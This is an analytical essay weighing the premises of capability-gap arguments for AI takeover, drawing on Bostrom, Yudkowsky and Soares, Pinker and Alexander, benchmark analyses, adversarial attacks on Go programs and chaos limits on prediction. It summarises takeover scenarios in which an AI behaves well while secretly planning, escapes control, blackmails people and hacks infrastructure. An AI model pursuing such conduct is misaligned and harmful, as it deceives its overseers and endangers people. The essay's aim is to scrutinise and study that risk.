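# Capability-gap arguments for AI catastrophe: the disputed premises and the evidence

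## What does a capability-gap argument claim?

According to a capability-gap argument, AI systems could end human control of the future because they would be so much more capable than people that people could not stop them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts divides the wider case for catastrophic risk from AI into three steps: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, the outcomes they pursue are likely to be terrible by human standards, and such systems could take the future away from humans. The capability gap belongs to the last step, so someone can accept that an AI system would pursue a terrible outcome and still doubt that it would achieve it.

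A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task that matters. It need not be conscious or think in a human way. A *misaligned AI* has goals that conflict with what its makers and users want. *Takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone survives. *Decisive strategic advantage* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from *Superintelligence* (2014), for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

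The *capability gap* is the difference in ability to reach goals against opposition between AI systems and the people, tools and institutions they would face. The definition includes opposition because it affects how much ability a goal requires. Bostrom concludes that a patient, united agent with no opponents would need only present human intelligence to spread through much of the reachable universe. Takeover is harder because somebody is trying to prevent it.

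### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can become far more capable than humans.
2. The excess covers the abilities that bring power, such as strategy, persuasion and the invention of new technology.
3. The gap opens before people and institutions adapt their defences.
4. The gap outweighs humanity's head start in resources, numbers and position.
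5. So a misaligned AI could take over.

If machines have little room to improve on the best humans, premise 1 is false and there is no large gap for the later premises to apply to. But premise 1 is less demanding than it looks. Bostrom counts two things as forms of superintelligence that might not seem to qualify: a mind that works like a human one but much faster, and a very large group of lesser minds working together. An AI system could qualify in either way without having an idea that was beyond a clever person.

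If AI systems instead pull far ahead in mathematics and programming but not in strategy or persuasion, premise 2 is false. The gap may still open overnight, but premise 4 becomes doubtful, because skill at proving theorems does not by itself outweigh an army. Premise 2 does not require one unified quantity called intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of the philosophical arguments, prefer the word "supercapability", since what counts is high ability at the various tasks that are useful for gaining power. A system that was very good at AI research could perhaps also build the social skills it lacked.

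Premise 3 is about how quickly the gap opens. If a gap of the right kind opens over decades, governments have time to harden their networks and companies have time to build AI systems that monitor other AI systems. The head start in premise 4 then grows along with the gap, so the AI needs a larger lead to overcome it. A slow gap removes the easiest way of defending premise 4, though it doesn't refute the premise outright.

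An AI system could have all of this and still lose, because people own the power stations, the weapons and the data centres on which it runs. In that case premise 4 is false and the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the gap is real. Handicap chess has a similar trade-off between skill and resources, since the stronger player starts without a piece.

The premises therefore depend on one another. A bigger gap makes the head start matter less. Saying that AI will be "much smarter than us" settles little without also specifying how much smarter it would have to be, at which tasks, and against which opponents.

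### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom answers "at what" with a list of six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
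| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. To have the superpower of social manipulation, an AI would have to be better at it than every government, advertising firm and political party put together; being able to out-argue any living person would not be enough. Under this definition, the step from superpowers to takeover is fairly short, and most of the difficulty is in establishing whether any system would ever reach that level.

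Bostrom sketches how an AI might take over. Researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. At some point it becomes the main force behind its own improvement and sets off an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid growth in ability driven by AI doing AI research. During the explosion it may acquire whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret, behaving well while it plans and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist. This story supports premise 3 in two ways. The explosion leaves defenders little time, and the secrecy keeps them from knowing that they should be using it. The story depends heavily on the explosion, because without it the seed AI would have to acquire all six superpowers in plain view.

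### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is the most confident recent statement of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares is its president. They argue that developers train AI systems by automatically adjusting billions of numbers and do not understand the result, so the systems will probably end up with strange goals and pursue them persistently. They expect pursuing those goals to require resources that people are using, and they expect people to lose the conflict that follows.

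AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) describes how humans might lose to AI. An AI system could start by getting people to act for it, either by paying them or by blackmailing them with stolen secrets. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a language model with an account on the social network X that asked its audience for money to rent a server, and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. An AI system could then break into the computers that run critical infrastructure, and later control machinery and robots directly. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of what is possible and do not claim to know the route. They distinguish "hard calls", such as how events will unfold, from "easy calls", such as who wins.

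They also argue for a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. In a fictional scenario in the book, an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" is enough, because it can copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than a person and work without breaks, while a human adult takes about twenty years to produce. The AI's advantage here comes mostly from numbers, speed and coordination, and little from superior insight. The book therefore contains two arguments, and evidence against one may not weaken the other. For example, hard limits on how well anyone can plan would rule out a vastly superior planner, but not a million tireless copies of a good one.

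The online resources for the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", list some of the objections the chapter addresses, including how an AI confined to a computer could threaten anyone (premise 4) and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop (premise 3). A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and says the book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

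### What the analogies can show

Much of the argument's popular force comes from comparisons. Bostrom compares humans with gorillas. Humans have a few mental abilities that other animals lack, so the gorillas' future now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He uses the comparison to support the link between intelligence and power, which mainly concerns premises 2 and 4.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a chess analogy. An amateur playing a champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single one of the champion's moves, and the champion is in the same position against Stockfish, a leading chess program. The analogy is a reply to people who demand a detailed takeover plan before they will worry, since someone can be nearly certain of the result without knowing the method.

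Yudkowsky has also likened the contest to the 11th century fighting the 21st. A medieval army with greater numbers, fighting on home ground, would still lose to weapons its commanders could not have imagined. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg makes the point more simply, with guns and swords.

Each of these comparisons describes a real way in which one side can be helpless, which shows that the conclusion is not absurd. But each also assumes something that the argument has to prove. Chess players begin with equal pieces and may not get help, switch off the opponent or change the rules, and the gap between an amateur and a champion is known from thousands of finished games. The modern army has modern factories behind it. An AI system on its first day would own no factories, so it would have to get its 22nd-century weapons built in today's factories.

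In a 2026 essay on how podcast guests talk about superintelligence, Notes from the Circus objects that the gorilla analogy shows listeners helplessness without explaining which capacities would put people in the gorilla's place, or how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who resist. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in Grace's reading guide, objects on biological grounds. He argues that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans and brought no comparable power, so a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

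To turn any of these comparisons into a premise, one has to identify the feature that decided the original contest and then show that AI systems would have it. The second step requires evidence about AI, which more comparisons like the one with gorillas can't provide.

### Rapid and gradual versions

Grace separates two ways in which superhuman AI might come to control the future, and the argument needs only one of them to work.

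In the rapid version, AI destroys humanity quickly because it is extraordinarily good at designing technology and scheming, or becomes so through an intelligence explosion. Grace adds that this might take exceptional intelligence, but a modest capability gap would be enough if some highly destructive idea lies only slightly beyond what people can think of.

In the gradual version, AI systems gain control without a coup. They are better than people at acquiring money, influence and resources, so their share rises until they hold most of what matters. This version depends much less on premise 3, since defenders may have decades to act and still not do so, but it does require the AI systems' advantage to last. As an invented example, suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth. If their holdings grow by 10% a year and everyone else's grow by 3%, they will own half after about seventy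 years. They don't need genius-level intelligence for this to happen. However, the example assumes that nobody taxes, breaks up or confiscates the holdings for seventy years, and that wealth on paper still gives control when the people who guarantee it object. Evidence of slow progress would therefore count against the rapid version much more than the gradual one.

### More capable than whom?

Writers on both sides slide between three yardsticks for the gap.

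The lowest standard of comparison is a single person. Most tests of AI systems use this standard, and so does the definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with the best human at each task. Meeting it is weak evidence that a system could take over, because no single person could stop a takeover or carry one out.

A more demanding standard compares the system with humanity as a whole, including its division of labour, armies and laboratories. Bostrom sets roughly this standard for the superpowers. A system might be better at economics than every individual economist and still have less knowledge of the economy than all the firms and ministries in it combined.

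The highest standard of comparison is humanity together with its own AI tools. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI catastrophe, relies on it in an interview that *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses. He forecasts that an AI trying to manipulate someone will be talking to that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block the attempt much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. In chess, for example, the program Stockfish beats every human, but a human who can consult Stockfish will usually hold it to a draw.

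The argument's conclusion depends on this last yardstick, since people under attack would use whatever they had. The yardstick does not necessarily favor them, because assistants count on the human side only if they are reliable and roughly as capable as the attacker, and they count on the attacker's side if they share its goals. Bostrom's phrase "the rest of the global civilization", read literally, already includes other people's AI systems, which makes the superpowers even harder to attain.

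### How often speakers rely on the gap

Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied where people who argue about AI risk disagree. They analyzed hundreds of episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. They used an ensemble of language models to break each guest's opinions about AI into a conclusion and the chain of premises supporting it, filling in premises the guest left unstated. Two human coders checked the chains for a sample of thirty speakers. The researchers then grouped chains with similar reasoning into "mechanisms".

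They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. In the mechanism closest to a pure capability-gap argument, AI overtakes humans and can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so people cannot control or contest it. This mechanism accounts for 6 of the 115 pessimistic chains, from four speakers.

That figure understates the gap's role. The most common pessimistic mechanism, with 14 chains from twelve speakers, begins with AI systems that are already vastly more capable, and most of its remaining steps concern their goals. In ten more chains, self-improving AI outruns human oversight, and another three end with a weaker side that can no longer contest the outcome. In all, the gap appears in 33 chains, a little under a third. Speakers assume it much more often than they argue for it. On the optimistic side, the most common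 mechanism, with 10 chains from ten speakers, is the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The interviews go back to 2018, so some of that confidence may reflect much weaker systems than today's.

The counts come from one podcast's guests speaking off the cuff, and grouping the chains differently would change them. A second result probably depends less on the grouping. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic chains from different speakers and found that 7,526 had incompatible conclusions. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, a clash that would remain even if the others were resolved. Forecasts made up a larger share of the roots than of the premises in the chains, by about 15 percentage points, and so did beliefs about cause and effect, by about 11. For claims about present facts, the share was about 20 points smaller.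 Whether and when a large gap will open is a forecast, and whether it would bring power is a belief about cause and effect. Across all the interviews, speakers left about a third of their cause-and-effect beliefs unstated.

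## Is intelligence general enough for one gap to cover everything?

Premise 2 holds that AI systems would exceed people at the abilities that bring power. The usual argument is that abilities tend to rise together, so a machine far ahead of people at mathematics would be far ahead at politics too. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found *Wired*, rejects this argument in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argues that intelligence consists of many types of cognition, each with its own scale, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

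Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people along many dimensions, but he doubts that one system will ever do everything better. To show how uneven intelligence is, he asks readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale, from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than a person in most other ways. Calculators and search engines already surpass people too, but only at particular tasks. Kelly doubts that a single system could surpass people at everything because engineers always face trade-offs and a general tool performs worse than a specialised one. He points out that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any human, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

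The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker gives a deeper reason for the same conclusion in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism whose design makes it good at some problems and bad at others. If he is right, nobody can place animals, dull people, clever people and superintelligence on one line and extend it, because they are different machines, not different amounts of one substance. The philosopher Tim Crane also denies that intelligence has a scale in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026).

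In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), Mike Brock argues that nobody has shown that intelligence can be measured on a single scale where equal steps represent equal amounts. He objects that Sam Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner both assume such a scale. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and extrapolated from there.

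This is a good objection to drawing straight lines on a graph, but the takeover argument needs only a weaker notion than a scale. In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström defines increasing an agent's intelligence as improving it along at least one dimension without making it worse along any other. By that definition, a human and a squirrel can't be ranked, since each beats the other at something. But a system that was at least as good as people at every task, and better at some, would be smarter than people in a clear sense. So "smarter than people" has a meaning, and Kelly's real disagreement is about whether any machine will ever fit it.

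His argument from trade-offs doesn't settle that. A designer with fixed resources has to give up some of one ability to improve another, but a designer with a hundred times as much computing power may be able to improve everything at once. The relevant comparison is also with people rather than specialised machines, and a general system could play chess worse than Stockfish and still beat every human player.

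### Müller and Cannon's two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. In their version of the argument, as Häggström sets it out, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about *general* intelligence, a collection of cognitive abilities that matches or exceeds the human level in all relevant respects. They think the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one happens to have. If each premise is true only in its own sense of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow.

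Their example is ethics. A system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains must exceed them at ethical reasoning too, so it ought to notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. A system with only instrumental intelligence might not notice, but it wouldn't be superintelligent in the sense the first premise uses.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and that he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. A paperclip maximiser could wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead, but it would need a standard to decide by, and its standard is the number of paperclips. An agent can also consider a thought without accepting it, and a cleverer agent is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. He leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths.

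That dispute is mostly about goals, but Häggström's answer also makes the capability gap harder to establish. If the argument depends only on the ability to reach goals, a high average across cognitive tasks no longer establishes its first premise. Its proponents have to show that the system can achieve its goals in the world, including when people are trying to stop it. Writers who call a system superintelligent because of its test scores, and then credit it with the power to outmanoeuvre governments, are making the switch that Müller and Cannon describe.

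### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI risk. Pinker declined, saying that debates with an audience vote reward quick put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He published his letter instead. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), he also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

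Alexander answered soon afterwards, beginning with Pinker's claim that intelligence is a mechanism. He first argues that the case for AI risk doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6, he says, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass people. Progress will presumably level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just short of human ability.

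He also appeals to the record. Pinker and Alexander had argued about the same subject in 2022. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and they did. The Korea Times reports in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI has since announced that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

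This record counts strongly against treating particular blunders as permanent limits, but it doesn't quite refute the mechanism view. Pinker could accept that each generation of models beats the last at everything and argue that this is because training builds better mechanisms for each kind of problem.

Alexander next argues that abilities go together. In humans, scores on all sorts of mental tests are positively correlated, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a *general factor*, or *g*, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation across tests. He cites similar findings in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that differences between species may come down to something as simple as the number of neurons. These studies counter Kelly's claim that no single measure of animal intelligence existed. They don't refute his squirrel example, though, because a factor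 that explains most of the variation between species is compatible with one species being extraordinary at burying acorns.

Words like "big" and "smart" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. A cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would be an extreme case too. He illustrates the point with a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It argues that calling anything simply "bigger" than a person is naive because size has many dimensions: some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake is long but not high.

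The parody refutes the claim that a comparison with many dimensions must be meaningless. It can't show that AI systems will exceed people in every dimension of intelligence, as cruise ships exceed people in height, length, width and weight. That is an empirical question, which Kelly had already raised.

Alexander answers that uneven ability is temporary. Today's systems are "spiky", far above people at some tasks and below them at others. But if they keep improving at everything, they will eventually surpass people even at the things they are relatively bad at.

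The logic is sound as long as every ability keeps rising, but the uneven stage can be long if some abilities rise much more slowly than others. Suppose a system starts at 50 points in both mathematics and political judgement, and the best humans score 100 in each. If it gains 10 points a generation in mathematics and 2 in political judgement, it matches the best humans at mathematics after five generations and at political judgement after twenty-five. For the twenty generations in between, it is superhuman at mathematics but still below the best humans in political judgement. If its political judgement levels off at 90, it stays below them indefinitely.

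Pinker published a much longer rejoinder in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire on the exchange, Hollis Robbins awards Pinker a point for describing intelligence as "a mechanism, not an elixir". Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 462* that he didn't feel the two had made progress. One reason may be that their claims can both be true. Pinker is talking about what intelligence is made of, and Alexander about whether the next system will have more of every ability.

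### How to extract a general factor from test scores

To look for a general factor among AI systems, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a standard test with fixed scoring. They subtract the column's average from each score and divide the result by the column's spread, so that every benchmark counts equally. They then choose a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible across models. That sum is the *first principal component*. If it accounts for a large share of the variation in the table, a single number per model reproduces most of the table. Psychologists usually obtain *g* with a closely related method.

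The first component's share of the variation depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. With eight benchmarks, the share would be 12.5% if they were uncorrelated and about 80% if every correlation were 0.77.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of 77 language models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The scores came from standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and short programming problems. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second was weighted mostly toward mathematics and code, and the third toward programming. Within a family of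 models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

Alexander describes the result as one factor explaining about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark". That is a little too strong, because the 80% applies to the whole table, and the share for a single benchmark can be well above or below it.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, builds its Capabilities Index differently. It gives each model one ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and with a slope of 1, a model one unit better should score 73%. Epoch fits all these values to the known scores at once. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can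 compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by assigning set values to two reference models.

The index is useful for tracking progress, but it can't be evidence that ability has one dimension, because its formula allows only one. When Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for further dimensions in 2025, he found a second component that separated models good at agentic work, meaning long tasks done using tools, from models good at mathematics and vision. He called it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which scored highest on it.

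Even a very large first component does not establish what causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If each test draws on a large random sample of many small, independent abilities, the samples overlap, so scores on the tests correlate. Pinker's mechanisms and Alexander's factor could therefore both exist.

The choice of models matters too, because Ruan and his co-authors' sample ran from small models to very large ones, and the large ones had received more of everything in training. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged two to eighteen because both increase with age, but that doesn't mean taller adults know more words. Alexander may need only a shared cause of this kind for forecasting. If more computing power raises every ability, it doesn't matter whether the abilities are really one thing.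 But the abilities that would help an AI gain power must then respond to the same cause, and benchmark results contain no information about untested abilities.

### Abilities outside the benchmarks

Political judgement is a good example. It includes knowing which general will refuse an order, or whether a threat will make an opponent give in or fight. Nobody has a benchmark for that, and it would be hard to write one, since the right answer may take years to emerge and no one learns what the other choice would have led to. The Korea Times points out that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. The same features make a subject easy to benchmark. The tests therefore tend to cover the subjects where AI systems learn fastest, and the common factor in their scores may overstate progress elsewhere.

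Alexander says that the models with the best scores are also better at "fuzzy" skills such as awareness of their situation, acting on their own initiative and planning over long periods. This is plausible to anyone who has used several generations of models, but it is an impression formed mostly from short tasks with cooperative users, which are quite different from governing a country or running a conspiracy. Forecasting questions and simulated businesses resemble those activities more closely.

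A chain of correlations doesn't establish that the general factor predicts real-world success either. Suppose the factor has a correlation of 0.7 with scores on a negotiation exercise, and those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with success in real negotiations. The correlation between the factor and real success could then be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. Zero would be a strange result, but the benchmarks alone don't exclude it.

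Epoch came close to testing this directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, so a single number fitted to benchmarks did not capture the difference in their performance on real work.

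The faults Epoch found matter for strategy as well as research. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the important findings and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and the tasks reflect one small organisation's idea of good work. A score of 82% against a professional standard also suggests that a system can do more than pass exams.

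*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by contrast, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. Google researchers wrote them, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as passed only if the model got it right repeatedly and in slightly different versions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

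The researchers conclude that ordinary benchmarks show how well a model can perform but not how badly. They searched for questions that models tend to get wrong, so the failure rate isn't typical of everyday use. A score of 96% on these questions can as easily support Alexander's argument, because the gaps are closing. The most persistent weakness is vision, which a system confined to text could often work around. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because a system attempting a takeover would have to complete many steps without revealing itself.

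### The superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

Go programs have been far stronger than the best human players since about 2017. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether one of the strongest, KataGo, could still be beaten. They trained a second program solely to beat it. Their first attack won by exploiting a technicality in the scoring rules computers use, and Go players objected that this was hardly a defeat. The next attack won without the technicality, in more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

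The attacking program plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones, a mistake that a human player of modest strength would not make. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to win 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked on other leading programs.

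KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Each gave some protection against the known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defense still beat it, mostly with variations on the same ring.

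So a system can be far better than people on average, in a narrow game that its makers understand completely, and still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit. A general factor wouldn't reveal the weakness, because the weakness hardly affects the system's record against ordinary opponents. But the attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't change while they practised. A defending population might not have these advantages, and a person who plays KataGo without knowing how to exploit the weakness will lose.

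### Superiority at everything, or at enough

People control the fate of squirrels even though they can't remember where thousands of acorns are buried, as squirrels can. People are also slower than horses and have a poorer sense of smell than dogs. These weaknesses haven't threatened human dominance because the animals can't turn their advantages into an effective defence. A squirrel, for example, can't use its better memory to protect itself from people. A takeover therefore doesn't require superiority at everything. Even if Kelly is right about every kind of mind, and AI will always be worse than people at something, that doesn't rule out a takeover.

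An AI system would need to be better than its opponents at enough things to carry out some plan, and have no weakness they could use to stop it. It could make up for some weaknesses with its strengths. A system with poor eyesight but plenty of money could pay people to look at things for it, and one that was excellent at AI research might build itself better eyes. But the people it hired might talk, and the research would take time and computing power that others may notice.

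A weakness is fatal only if opponents find it, the system's plan exposes it, and they act before the system repairs it. KataGo beat everyone for years before researchers deliberately searched for its flaw and found it. Defenders could search in the same way if they had long access to a system or a closely related one, but they would have no opportunity to do so with a new system developed in secret.

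People have weaknesses too, and an AI system could look for them. But people differ, so a trick that deceives one official may fail on the next. Identical copies of an AI system would share their blind spots, so a method that defeats one copy should work on the others until they change. That is a disadvantage for the army of copies on which Yudkowsky and Soares's lower threshold relies.

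## How far above human performance can a machine go?

Even an AI system with no blind spots could outperform people only as far as the task allows. Nobody will play noughts and crosses much better than a bright ten-year-old, because correct play never loses and is easy to learn. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Premise 1 requires plenty of headroom at the tasks that bring power. Grace guesses that there is a lot, but calls this an open question and sorts tasks by how much headroom they seem to have.

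Some tasks leave little room for improvement because people are already close to the limit. No machine can solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than an expert, and no designer can make a fork twice as good, since a handle with prongs already does most of what people want from a fork. Other tasks become intractable just beyond the human level. If the work needed to find a factory's best schedule doubles with every job added, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more jobs, because twenty doublings multiply the work by about a million. Grace puts predicting the weather in this group too.

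Machines can probably far outperform people at tasks where human methods are clumsy. For example, people can hold only a few digits in mind, so it could have been predicted that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. The potential gap is also large for tasks where finishing twice as fast is twice as good and most of the time is spent thinking.

Contests are harder to classify. Extra skill remains useful as long as opponents also improve, but the gains cancel out. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with everything else unchanged. A takeover, though, depends on whether one side can beat the other, and a small edge may be enough. In June 1944 Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the weather over the English Channel that German forecasters missed, and the Normandy landings caught the defenders off guard. An edge in skill can only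 matter if the contest has some depth, unlike noughts and crosses, where two competent players draw every game.

### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, because any limit on such a system also applies to less capable ones. They argue against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object could calculate the whole future.

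In a *chaotic system*, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even approximate prediction fails beyond some horizon. Some error is always present, because instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty about atoms that nobody can remove.

A short calculation gives the horizon. Let δ be the error in the starting measurement, and let λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, be the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t* the error is δe^(λ*t*). Let Δ be the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, which happens at time

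*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error is a hundred times the starting error. Then *T* is about 13 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to about 33 days. The gain is 20 days because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and each doubling takes two days. Another thousandfold improvement would buy only another 20. A superintelligence could reduce δ by designing better instruments, but λ is a property of the atmosphere.

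*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) adds the theoretical result that an algorithm cannot, in general, compute its own maximum prediction horizon. This may matter little in practice, since forecasters can estimate how far ahead their forecasts stay accurate by checking old ones against what happened.

Heninger and Johnson think intelligence is still useful in chaotic systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in April, and a superintelligence might be much better than people at predicting such statistics. In some systems, the statistics also shift unpredictably, so even they can't be predicted. Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if whole brains do too, a superintelligence could not always foresee how someone would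 respond to a lie or a threat. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much chaos in the brain affects what people do.

### Testing the two-week limit

The formula assumes that errors grow at the same rate however small they are, which may not hold for real weather. An error about a single thunderstorm grows much faster than an error about a weather system the size of France, and it then spreads to larger scales. Finer measurements therefore extend the forecast by less and less. To use invented numbers, suppose that halving the size of the smallest detail observed adds five days, and that each further halving adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never reaches ten days, however good the instruments become.

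*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes a fixed horizon of this kind, which seems to hold no matter how small the initial uncertainty. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that tiny disturbances in physics-based weather models affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit using GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. They ran it from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. Each time, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In 61 cases that they calculated with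 greater numerical precision, the forecasts kept some skill to about 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim showed that GraphCast can follow a month of real weather from certain starting conditions. Finding those conditions requires knowing the outcome, so nobody could forecast next month's weather this way. The conditions might describe the atmosphere better than the original data did, or they might only cancel out GraphCast's mistakes. To find out, the researchers ran another AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same conditions. Its average improvement peaked at 21%, on the fourth day, so much of GraphCast's gain probably came from cancelling its mistakes.

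Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports that reading. When they kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast, errors fell by a similar amount. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the remaining changes corrected real errors in the data.

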